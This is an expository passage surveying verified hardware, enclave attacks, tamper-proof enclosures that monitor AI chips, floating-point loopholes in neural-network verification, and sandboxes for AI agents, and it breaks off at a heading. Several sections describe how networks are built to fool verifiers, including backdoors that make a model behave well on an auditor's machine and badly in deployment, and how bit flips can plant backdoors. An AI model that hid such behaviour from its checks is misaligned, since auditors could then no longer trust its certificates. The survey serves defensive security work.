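Knox and its successor Parfait are tools for proving that such a device gives correct replies and leaks nothing else. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) used Parfait to verify four devices. In its model, the attacker can set every digital input wire and read every output wire at each clock cycle.

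The proof compares two situations. In the first, the attacker deals with the real device. In the second, the attacker deals with an emulator, a program that does not know the device's secrets. The emulator can only send commands to the specification and receive the permitted replies. Let Mᵢ be the device, Mₛ the specification, e the emulator, and d the driver that turns commands into signals on the wires. The device is secure if

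there is an e such that (Mᵢ with d) ≈ (Mₛ with e)

where ≈ means that no sequence of commands or signals can tell the two apart. If the emulator can reproduce every signal without the secrets, the signals reveal nothing about them beyond what the specification permits.

Suppose a device takes one cycle longer to reply when a secret bit is 1. The emulator has no access to the bit, so it cannot determine when to send the reply, and the proof fails. Ordinary refinement can miss such a leak.

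Knox proved this relation in a single step, which was too hard for devices that use public-key cryptography. Parfait divides the proof into steps between five levels, from the specification to the circuit. Athalye and colleagues proved that if the relation holds at each step, it holds between the specification and the circuit.

Their largest device, which signs certificates, has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of circuit description, but its specification is only about 40 lines. Once the tools existed, the researchers needed two hours to write and verify a second application, which hashes passwords, and two more hours to move the work to another processor. Checking the signing device took up to 100 hours of computation, because the device runs for tens of millions of clock cycles.

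The verified device made 1.1 signatures a second, while two commercial products made 12.5 and 13.7. The products use different processors, so the comparison is rough, but most of the slowdown comes from the verified compiler. The method works only for simple processors, and the researchers expect fast ones to need new techniques.

Parfait's threat model covers an attacker who has taken over the computer the device is connected to. It excludes physical attacks and leaks through power use, temperature and electromagnetic radiation, so it does not cover an attacker who owns the device and can attach instruments to it.

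### Larger systems and larger processors

In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) proved that a small networked controller that switches a lightbulb on and off works correctly. One theorem covers its application, device drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor. In a talk about the project, *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*, Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter (2020) explained that they had also combined the verified hardware with mainstream software, and the verified software with mainstream hardware, to check that each worked outside the proof.

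*Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) verified all the software on a server that changes one stored bit when it receives an authenticated message. The paper proved that the server responds correctly and never exceeds a fixed amount of memory. The theorem is about machine code, so it assumes the processor runs that code correctly.

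AI has since made much larger software proofs practical. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verified xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. AI agents helped write about 1.6 million lines of proof, and the project took 102 days. The proof covers the boot code, assembly code, virtual memory and direct memory access by devices, all of which seL4's proofs assume are correct. It also covers several processor cores running at once.

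The xv6 proof does not establish secrecy, and it holds only if its model of the hardware is accurate. That model includes the official formal description of the RISC-V instruction set. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in that description, as well as 11 bugs in xv6.

Processors closer to those in servers have more complicated instruction sets. One example is Morello, a prototype that Arm based on one of its high-performance designs. It includes hardware memory protection from a project called CHERI. Ordinary programs refer to memory by a numerical address, but CHERI programs use capabilities, which combine an address with limits on what the program may access. A hidden tag prevents programs from forging capabilities.

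Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues proved that Morello's instruction set enforces the central rule of CHERI, as they describe on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security research blog. Let R(σ) be all the capabilities that software can obtain from state σ by permitted operations. Roughly, the theorem is that

R(σ′) ⊆ R(σ)

whenever the machine moves from σ to σ′ without handing control to another part of the system. Whatever program is running, it can give up access to memory but can't gain any.

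Morello's specification was 62,000 lines long in Arm's own notation and 210,000 after translation for the theorem prover. The main proof took about 24 person-months, after 23 months of preparatory work. The proof revealed three errors that would have broken the rule, and Arm corrected them before manufacture.

The rule describes a single run, so refinement would preserve it on any chip that implements the instruction set correctly. But the researchers did not prove that Morello's circuits implement it correctly, a proof they considered beyond the state of the art. They also left out timing, power use and interactions between cores.

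| System | What the proof guarantees | Does it cover timing? | Lowest layer in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security devices (Athalye and colleagues) | Correct replies and no other leaks | Yes, to the clock cycle | Circuit-level design |
| Proof checker on Silver (Lööw) | Correct results | No | Circuit-level design |
| Lightbulb controller (Erbsen and colleagues) | Correct behaviour | No | Processor design |
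| Cryptographic server (Erbsen and colleagues) | Correct behaviour within a fixed amount of memory | No | Machine code |
| xv6 (Kaashoek and Zeldovich) | Programs cannot corrupt the kernel, and files survive power failures | No | Instruction set, memory and devices |
| Morello (Light Blue Touchpaper) | Programs cannot gain access to memory | No | Instruction set |

### From a circuit to a chip

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare predicted that proofs about a program, its compiler and its hardware would let people trust the results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Lööw quotes this as an early statement of the same goal. Even a proof that covers the circuit-level design does not cover the physical electronics, which have to be checked by other methods.

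Software translates the design into a network of small standard circuits called cells. It then gives each cell a position on the chip and plans the wires between the cells. The manufacturer uses this layout to form the transistors and metal connections.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) follows a small processor through most of these steps. Hickey directed AI agents that produced a verified compiler, other software and the processor design in five weeks. He then sent the design for manufacture. The proof checker Lean verified the first part of the chain. Separate programs checked that later versions of the circuit were logically equivalent to earlier ones, because no general tool could yet import ordinary circuit descriptions into Lean.

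The proofs covered only part of the processor. In the version Hickey first submitted in August 2026, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements came from designs that Lean had checked. AI agents wrote the rest of the circuit description without such proofs. Hickey's method lets a theorem rely on facts from another discipline, such as semiconductor physics, if they are stated as assumptions.

In the revised layout, 2,397 of the 11,212 logic cells are there for physical reasons: they delay or strengthen signals. In a logical model these cells do nothing, because each one's output is the same as its input, but without them some signals might arrive at the wrong time.

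A storage element captures its input at each clock tick, and the input must stay steady for a short time before and after. Let T be the time between ticks, s the steady time needed before a tick, and h the steady time needed after it. If d is the time a signal takes to travel from one storage element to the next, then

h ≤ d ≤ T − s

has to hold for every path, ignoring small differences in when the tick reaches each element. If a signal is too slow, the element may capture the old value. If it is too fast, the new value may arrive before the element has safely captured the old one.

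The value of d depends on voltage, temperature and small manufacturing variations. Engineers calculate it for a stated range of conditions and leave a margin. The circuit-level design contains no voltages, so it is accurate only within that range. An attacker who controls the power supply may be able to push the chip outside that range. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that a brief voltage disturbance can make an unprotected device accept software with an invalid signature. A bit can also change if a storage element loses or gains charge, even when every signal arrives on time.

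Tests can at least show whether a finished chip behaves like its model. After the FM9001, a verified processor from an earlier project, was manufactured, the researchers ran programs on it and examined it with a chip tester, and it passed every test. One program, which had been proved to win the game Nim whenever possible, did so on the real chip. These tests sampled the chip's behaviour under normal conditions, so they are weaker evidence about a chip under attack.

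### What an enclave promises

Tegmark and Omohundro cite two secure enclaves. Apple's Secure Enclave stores keys and handles encryption, and Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects selected programs and their data on an ordinary processor. Eldridge and colleagues (2022) explain that enclaves such as SGX are meant to resist tampering even if an attacker has taken over the operating system.

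An enclave can also prove its identity to a distant user through a process called attestation. The processor calculates a short fingerprint of the program in the enclave and signs it with a secret key. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the fingerprint. To conclude that a genuine processor is running the program, the user must also assume that the key has never left such a processor.

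Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are using attestation to create credible records of how developers trained an AI model. Here the user may distrust the computer's owner, who can open the machine and reach the components inside.

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 showed what a server's owner could do. All required physical access to the connection between the server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used equipment costing about $50 to defeat SGX and AMD's equivalent for virtual machines on servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an SGX attestation key.

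The third attack, TEE.fail, extended these results to DDR5 memory and to newer Intel and AMD protections. It also showed that stolen keys could undermine attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, so that an AI program could appear to be protected when it was not.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside their products' threat models, so the attacks did not contradict what the companies had promised. But a company or government that wants to check how a rival uses its AI chips has to consider that the rival may have physical access to them. Enclaves whose threat models exclude physical attacks can't make that check reliable without additional protection, such as guards or a sealed case.

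Proofs about an enclave's software would not have prevented these attacks. For example, *ACE* (2025) describes a system that protects virtual machines on small RISC-V processors, with proofs that core parts of its code use memory safely. Such proofs rule out memory-safety bugs in that code, but they assume that memory returns what the processor stored there.

### Guarantees attached to AI chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would add the missing physical protection. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Ammann and Dalrymple, propose placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. This guarantee processor could block forbidden uses. It could also confirm, without revealing the AI model, that a developer had kept to an agreed limit on computation, for example.

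The enclosure would also contain the AI chip's memory, so an attacker would have to get through the enclosure to reach the connection that the 2025 attacks exploited. If it detected tampering, it would erase the secret keys, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The detection system would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

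Petrie and Aarne set different standards for two kinds of attack. The device must protect against non-invasive attacks, which leave the enclosure intact and which an attacker could repeat on many devices. These include side channels through timing or power use. The device only has to resist invasive attacks, which break into the enclosure, and have some way to reveal or respond to them. These are design goals, and the proposal includes no proof that a particular enclosure meets them.

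How strong the enclosure must be depends on its use. To check a claim about past computation, it may be enough that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. Suppose someone has tampered with a fraction p of all devices, and the enclosure shows signs of this with probability q. If inspectors examine n devices chosen at random, the chance that they find nothing is about

(1 − pq)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent, q at 90 per cent and n at 500, the inspectors will miss the tampering about 1 per cent of the time. But if the attacker has opened only one device in 100,000, they will miss it more than 99 per cent of the time.

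A single altered DNA synthesiser might be enough to make a dangerous virus, so each machine in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs much stronger protection. A key taken from one AI chip might also let an attacker sign false claims about other machines. Inspections provide little protection against this unless the system limits which machines each key can sign claims about and can cancel stolen keys.

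Enforcing a promise about a chip's future use requires an enclosure that responds to tampering, because the owner may no longer care about being caught. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the chip to disable itself before an attacker can bypass the rules or extract the keys.

The guarantee processor is more realistic to verify than the AI chip. It would have an open design, and it could sit between the AI chip and the outside world, so users would not have to trust what happens inside the chip. The processor would still have to handle far more data than the security devices Athalye and colleagues verified.

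Time is another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that chips with the technology built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected chips in frontier AI development. Adding a separate device to existing chips would be faster, but attackers might find the device easier to disconnect. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions may have to compromise on security.

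### A test with an open attack

The systems verified so far support Tegmark and Omohundro's hope that engineers can prove that the logic of a small proof-checking device is correct. Parfait's proofs also cover timing. None of these systems provides evidence that such a device can resist attack by an expert who owns it. Parfait's proofs do not cover that attacker, and the FM9001 tests checked only whether the chip worked.

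A useful experiment would be to build a guarantee processor that lets an AI chip run only programs with a valid proof or signature. Its makers would publish the design and a proof that covers it down to at least the network of cells. They would give attackers several finished devices in their enclosures, let them use any instruments, and offer a large reward for extracting a key or running a forbidden program. An independent laboratory would open other devices from the same batch and compare them with the published layout.

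If an attacker succeeded by exploiting a fault in the proved logic, that would be surprising and would cast doubt on the proof tools or the specification. If the attacker instead extracted information from the hardware's power use or got around the tamper sensors, that would support Dickson's view that the remaining risk lies in the physical device. If well-funded attackers failed for several years, users would have good reason to trust that design, but they would still not have the proof Tegmark and Omohundro want, which would cover every physically possible attack.

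## Do proofs about neural networks survive real arithmetic and bit flips?

A neural network runs on the same hardware as any other program, so a proof about it depends on how the chip does arithmetic and whether the stored network stays intact. Most network verifiers ignore both. They treat the network as a formula over real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but chips round most results.

### What a network verifier proves

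An image-recognition network takes a list of numbers, one for each pixel or colour value, and produces a score for each possible answer. Its answer is the one with the highest score. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative results with zero.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the usual form of a safety property for a network f:

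x ∈ D_in ⇒ f(x) ∈ D_out

For every input x in a stated set, the output must lie in a permitted set. The best-known example is robustness. An image c is robust at distance ε if

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⇒ answer(x) = answer(c)

so that no change smaller than ε alters the answer. The answer may still be wrong, since robustness requires only that it stay the same.

A complete verifier can in principle decide whether any such property holds, but the problem is NP-complete for common networks, and networks with more than a few million neurons remain difficult. Incomplete verifiers are faster but sometimes fail to certify an image that is robust. One incomplete method uses a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how quickly the scores can change. Let m(x) be the margin, the gap between the highest score and a competing one. If changing the input by a distance d never changes the margin by more than L × d, then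 x is robust against that competitor whenever

m(x) > L × ε

Suppose the margin is 0.9, L is 2 and ε is 0.3. The margin can fall by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the same answer still scores highest by at least 0.3. This check takes milliseconds, but it assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers.

### Why the order of additions changes the result

Chips store most fractions in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three decimal digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Small errors like this make the order of additions matter. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from an AI company, gives an example with three numbers in the standard 64-bit format:

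(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

On the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰, so the chip rounds it away before the subtraction. On the second line, the large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. The post also adds eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

A large language model adds up thousands of products at a time, and a graphics processor shares this work among many cores. Thinking Machines attributes varying results to changes in the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. With many requests, each core can do a whole sum by itself, but with few, the software may split each sum between several cores to keep them all in use, and then add the parts together. This groups the additions differently, so they round differently. People often attribute the variation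 to cores adding their parts in whatever order they finish, but when Thinking Machines ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical to the last bit.

In one test, the first row of a matrix product differed by up to 1,669 depending on whether the processor calculated it alone or with 2,047 other rows. The test used unusually large numbers, with products of up to a million. When a chatbot answers a question, the number of rows calculated together depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The same question can therefore produce different word scores, even when the model always picks the highest-scoring word. Programmers can prevent this by keeping the order of additions the same however many rows are calculated together, though this usually slows the calculation somewhat.

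### Networks that passed verification and still failed

Jia and Rinard (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, 2020) tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They ran networks it had approved using five methods of calculation offered by PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, with two on ordinary processors and three on Nvidia graphics processors. They then looked for images that the verifier had certified as robust but for which a change within the permitted distance altered the running network's answer. They found such an image in 82 of 320 cases. A fast method that rounds less accurately than the others accounted for 32 of the 82.

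The researchers had adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier only just accepted it, so the result does not mean that ordinary images are often at risk. Jia and Rinard reject the fix of verifying a network at a distance of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that such a margin is large enough, and an attacker who supplies the network can make its rounding errors much larger.

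In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network of this kind. Part of it adds a huge number, its negative and a 1, as in the three-number example. When the network runs, the huge numbers cancel first and the 1 remains. MIPVerify did the additions in a different order and lost the 1, so a part of the network that could change the answer appeared to do nothing. They used this to hide a backdoor, which makes the network misbehave when the image contains a certain pattern. The basic version of their network fooled the verifier in every setting they tried. Slightly altering the weights stops this attack, but they expected other attacks to be possible.

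*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes later backdoors, from 2025, that are triggered by properties of the machine running the network, such as the order in which it adds numbers or the precision it uses, rather than by a special image. A network with such a backdoor could behave well on an auditor's computer and badly on the computer where a company deploys it.

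Murray, who had earlier worked on seL4's confidentiality proof, then tested whether a cautious method, the Lipschitz check, would avoid such failures. It usually overestimates how much a network's scores can change, which might leave enough room for rounding errors. Murray used a formally verified certifier that does its own calculations in exact fractions. On three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less. A search of the test images found none at the distances normally used for these networks, 0.14 to 0.3.

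Murray then altered the networks by adding a large constant in one layer and cancelling it in the next. This makes almost no difference in real arithmetic, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. A network that reads handwritten digits still got 98.33 per cent of test images right, down from 98.40, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false, because Murray found an image within the permitted distance of the original that the network classified differently. On a network that recognises small photographs, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9 per cent of those issued. Both counts are minimums because the search could have missed other false certificates.

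Hatfield-Dodds has said that conclusions about a network are "completely irrelevant" if they treat floating-point numbers as real ones. That is too strong for Murray's normally trained networks, because the search found no counterexamples to their certificates at the usual distances. But the warning is fair for a network from someone with a reason to cheat, because a certifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered network from the unaltered one.

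### A certificate that allows for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical, so no value of L limits the change in the way the check requires. Murray instead keeps the constant for the real-number network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. If m̂(x) is the margin that the chip computes, the new condition is

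m̂(x) − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

The computed margin at x may be too high by up to E₁, the true margin may fall by up to L × ε between x and a nearby image, and the computed margin at that image may be too low by up to E₂. If the computed margin at x is larger than the sum of these three amounts, the chip gives the same answer for both images. In the earlier example, if E₁ and E₂ were both 0.01, a margin of 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.28 would remain.

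The allowances come from a standard result about sums. Apart from a tiny term for numbers very close to zero, the rounding error in a sum of n products is at most γ times the total size of the products, ignoring their signs, where

γ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

and u is the largest relative error in one operation. This holds for every order of addition, so it also covers a machine whose order varies. For 32-bit numbers, u is 2⁻²⁴. The photographs have 3,072 colour values, which makes γ about 0.0002 in the network's first layer. For 16-bit numbers, u is 2⁻¹¹ and γ is about 3.5. The possible error is then larger than the sum itself could ever be, and the bound is useless.

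The table shows the percentage of test images or records that Murray's method certified for six networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. The last column uses measurements from a more precise run of each network, which tighten the allowances while keeping them safe.

| Task | Real arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
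| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

Allowing for rounding error removed few certificates on most of the networks. It removed the most on photographs, because these inputs are large compared with the changes being certified, which makes the rounding allowance large too. The method rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and it certified nothing on the altered networks. The allowance removed no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certified no images.

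A rival tool, ERAN, also accounts for rounding. Its 32-bit version certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks, because it adds an error allowance for each product and these allowances accumulate through the layers. The difference between the tools suggests that including rounding leads to fewer certifications partly because of the proof method, and that better methods can reduce this loss.

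Murray's theorems are machine-checked, but the program that applies them is ordinary Python. The theorems also assume that the chip follows the standard rules of floating-point arithmetic. Large AI models usually run on reduced-precision chips and use software that merges several operations into one, but Murray leaves both to future work.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its arithmetic. Rounding can break even simple properties. For example, the function x / (|x| + 1) never decreases as x rises in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 as x rises from 15 to 15.000003. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11 per cent of cases, a wrong one in 3 per cent, and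 none in most of the rest. The team concluded that the tools were not ready for this work, though they had been improving.

### The dispute over intervals

In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed a library of popular machine-learning methods with provable limits on their behaviour. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would achieve useful limits by the end of 2026, partly because graphics processors give varying results and use many different number formats.

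Omohundro replied that a proof can establish safety without predicting the exact result. It can enclose each value in an interval that is certain to contain it, then show that the output's interval lies outside the unsafe region. For example, if a sum always falls between 0.49 and 0.51 and only values above 0.6 are unsafe, the order of additions doesn't affect safety.

A critic answered that for a model like Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, the intervals would become too wide to rule anything out. Large language models have dozens of layers. If each layer doubles the width of an interval, an initial rounding error of 2⁻²⁴ grows to 1 after 24 layers, and an initial error of 2⁻¹¹ does so after 11.

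Omohundro agreed that simple interval arithmetic can give very poor results, and gave the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as if they could differ, so it computes a minimum of 0 − 1 = −1 and a maximum of 1 − 0 = 1. The resulting interval, [−1, 1], contains the correct answer but is far too wide.

Splitting the input range narrows the result. If x lies between 0 and ½, or between ½ and 1, the same calculation gives [−½, ½]. With 1,000 equal pieces, it gives [−0.001, 0.001]. But the number of pieces multiplies with each additional input. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel digit image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cases, or about 10²³⁶. A cleverer method tracks that both values are the same x and gets 0 immediately. Omohundro expects advanced AI theorem provers to find such connections in complicated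 functions. The critic agreed that they would improve on simple intervals, but said that tracking every connection takes exponential time.

Better provers can help only when the interval is wide because the method is crude. If rounding errors chosen by an attacker really could make a model misbehave, no method can prove that they couldn't. The critic believes this is true of the fast software that currently runs large models, and that someone who controlled the order of additions could influence a model to a dangerous extent. The critic bases this on how much results vary in practice and did not measure the worst case.

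The critic concluded that developers have to assume rounding is "non-adversarial aka random", and that this assumption is reasonable. Murray's normally trained networks support it, since their errors were too small to matter at the usual distances. The assumption is weaker when an attacker can influence the conditions. Anyone who sends requests to a shared server can affect its batch size, and therefore the order of additions, but they can only choose among a few orders and can't control each error. Someone who supplies the weights has much more influence, as the altered networks showed.

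For small networks in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray's results also support Omohundro, because they include a worst-case bound that covers every order of addition and is still useful. For 16-bit arithmetic, the critic is right about current methods. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, which reduces the error. Murray expects modelling this to make certificates possible at lower precision. These results do not extend to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

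Some systems allow a measured amount of rounding error. *TAO* (2025) describes a way to check that a remote company ran a network correctly, even though its machines may round differently from the customer's. It accepts a result if the error in each operation stays within a limit based partly on worst-case theory and partly on errors seen in tests. The tests make the limits tight enough to be useful, but they measure typical errors, so they cannot show how much a deliberately chosen error could change the result.

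### Proving the action instead of the network

Omohundro's fallback is to leave the large model unverified and apply the proofs to what it proposes, such as a program, a set of control rules or a small network. If the model can't supply a proof, he says, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting."

The critic replied that developers who applied this to every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly be unable to compete, even after a huge effort to improve verification. That objection is weaker where a simple program can do the job well, and stronger for tasks such as conversation or scientific research, where nobody knows how to write the rules as a short program.

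The fallback avoids most of the rounding problem if the output is a program that uses whole numbers, which a computer can add exactly as long as they fit in the available space. The problem is hardest if the output is a small network, because the untrusted model chooses the weights and we can't assume that the rounding errors are harmless. The proof would have to cover those errors, as Murray's method does.

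Another solution is to design the network so that rounding errors disappear. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a layer's inputs to multiples of a step s₀ and its weights to multiples of a step s₁. Every exact sum is then a multiple of s₀ × s₁. If E is the largest possible rounding error and

s₀ × s₁ > 2E

then rounding each result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer. For example, if every exact sum is a whole number and the error is always below 0.5, a computed result of 41.8 must really be 42. Refreshing a memory cell works on the same principle. The verifier and the chip then agree exactly, whatever order the chip uses. The disadvantage is that the network has to work with coarser numbers, and in 2020 researchers had studied robust training for such networks much less than for ordinary ones.

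### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Rounding errors are usually small, but a bit flip can change a weight enormously. In the common 16-bit format, one bit stores the sign, five store an exponent e, and ten store a fraction f between 0 and 1. For most numbers, the value is

± (1 + f) × 2^(e − 15)

The effect of a bit flip depends on the bit's position. In 16-bit floating point, the number 0.5 has a fraction f of 0 and a stored exponent e of 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits gives 11110, or 30, which changes the value to 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

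| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | About 0.5005 |
| First bit of the fraction | 0.75 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Last bit of the exponent | 1 |
| First bit of the exponent | 32,768 |

Most of these changes would probably make little difference in a network with millions of weights. The last one multiplies the weight by 65,536, so its product can be far larger than every other term in the sum. If the weight had been exactly 1, the same flip would have turned it into the code for infinity.

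The GPUHammer experiments showed that a Rowhammer attack could cut a model's accuracy by more than half by flipping a single bit, the first exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. Lin and colleagues found at least one flip in each of the four memory banks they attacked. They tested models such as AlexNet and ResNet50, not language models. The attacker needs to run programs on the same GPU as the victim and have data in the same memory bank, which can happen when cloud customers take turns on a GPU. Nvidia confirmed the problem.

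Lin and colleagues did not attack cards with error-correcting memory turned on, leaving that for later work. Error correction would normally repair a single flip like the ones they used. Bit flips can also do worse than reduce a model's accuracy. In earlier research they cite, flips inserted a backdoor into a model, so that it misbehaved only when an attacker wanted it to.

### Which proofs a flip voids

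A robustness certificate is a theorem about particular weights. After a bit flip, the chip runs a different network, and the certificate no longer applies. In the Lipschitz check, the constant L depends on how much each layer can magnify its input, which is at least the size of the layer's largest weight. If a layer could magnify its input by at most 2 before the flip, and the flip turns one of its weights into 32,768, that limit rises by a factor of at least 16,384. With the same margin, a certificate that held up to a distance of 0.3 would now hold up to at most about 0.00002.

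The same applies to any proof that uses the values of the weights, such as a proof that a network's outputs stay within a limit or that a small network steers a vehicle safely. Murray's allowances for rounding do not help, because they assume that the stored weights are correct. Checking the weights against a cryptographic fingerprint when the model loads does not catch a flip that happens afterwards.

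A designer could try to prove that a network stays robust after any single flip. Murray's smallest image network has about 216,000 weights, which at 32 bits each gives about 6.9 million versions with one flipped bit. Murray's program needed roughly five seconds to analyse the weights of the digit-reading network. At that speed, checking every version separately would take about 400 days. Many of the checks would probably fail anyway, since a single flip can ruin a network. Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers would limit the damage, because one flip can change such a weight by at most 128 steps, half its range. A proof could account for a change of that size more easily than a jump from 0.5 to 32,768.

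A proof that holds for all possible weights still holds after a bit flip in any of them. Examples include a proof that the program running the network never reads beyond the end of an array, and a proof that a gatekeeper blocks every forbidden action, whatever the network proposes. Flips in the weights might still make the network propose worse actions or none at all. The gatekeeper's protection is lost if flips can also reach its code and data, so a designer who relies on it has good reason to keep that code and data in separate memory that programs on the graphics processor cannot disturb.

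## What has broken the sandboxes around AI agents so far?

AI agents write and run programs, so operators have to isolate those programs from the rest of the machine. Every sandbox that does this depends on chips that can leak secrets or corrupt memory. Whether these hardware flaws are the weakest point in practice depends on how operators build sandboxes and what has caused sandboxes to fail.

### How operators isolate an agent's code

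The container, the lightest common sandbox design, gives a program its own view of the machine's files, but all containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that untrusted code in a container is a potential risk to that kernel. An attacker who takes over the kernel controls the whole machine.

The sandbox gVisor puts a second kernel between the sandboxed code and the real kernel. Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation* explains that this second kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles the requests that the code would otherwise make to the real one. Tan, Liu and Chen, engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, report running millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents.

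A virtual machine imitates a complete computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor keeps the virtual machines on a server apart. Virtual machines are better isolated than containers, but they use more memory and take longer to start. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, developed Firecracker to reduce both memory use and startup time. Firecracker runs small virtual machines that imitate only a few devices. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, a Firecracker virtual machine can start running a customer's code in as little as 125 milliseconds.

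All these designs let several customers' programs share a processor and memory chips, and none changes how the chips behave. gVisor's *Security Model* acknowledges that any code on a system, whether it runs directly on the machine, in a sandbox or in a virtual machine, may be able to exploit hardware side channels. It adds that many of the real kernel's defences still work when a sandbox runs on top.

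### What operators require of the hardware

Firecracker's developers tell operators to configure the hardware themselves. As of December 2024, Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* strongly advised anyone running code for several customers to turn off simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets two programs run on one processor core at once and share its small caches and buffers. The document also told operators to check that the kernel's defences against Meltdown and Spectre were on, and to stop the kernel from merging identical memory pages from different virtual machines. It recommended DDR4 memory with target row refresh and error correction to defend against Rowhammer.

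These settings reduce the risk but do not put a limit on it. Attackers evaded target row refresh in 2020, and researchers have flipped bits in error-correcting DDR4 memory. They also cost money. Turning off SMT can reduce a processor's computing power by up to 30 per cent, so an operator that sells short tasks can serve fewer customers on the same server.

In *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) found that Firecracker adds almost no protection of its own against Spectre and a related group of leaks. It relies on the kernel and on updates to the processor's internal software. One form of Spectre still worked with the recommended defences on and SMT off. AWS agreed that Firecracker does not provide this protection by itself, but told the researchers that additional measures protected its own services and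 that it planned to update its advice.

AWS has stricter rules for EC2, its service for renting out virtual machines. Two customers never use the same core at the same time. Most virtual machines keep their own cores for as long as they run, so they don't share the caches inside a core. On the cheaper "burstable" types, customers may take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears the core's hidden state at each switch. Some sizes of virtual machine can still share the large outer cache, though AWS says they do not use the same part of it at the same time. Customers can also pay for servers that nobody else uses.

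These rules resemble time protection, which also divides or clears hidden state. AWS describes them as strong mitigations but does not claim to have proved that no timing leak remains. They also offer less protection against Rowhammer, because two customers with separate cores may still have data in the same memory chip.

Ordinary operating systems allow some leakage by design. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) gives the example of Linux, which does not clear the caches when its kernel returns control to a program, so the program can learn something about which memory addresses the kernel has just used. Linux does clear certain other buffers, which should keep the rest of the kernel's data secret. The paper treats this as an implicit contract, and counts a processor as violating isolation only if it reveals more than those addresses and the path the kernel's code took. An operator who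 relies on such a system to contain an agent accepts the same leakage, perhaps unknowingly.

### What Amazon has proved about Nitro

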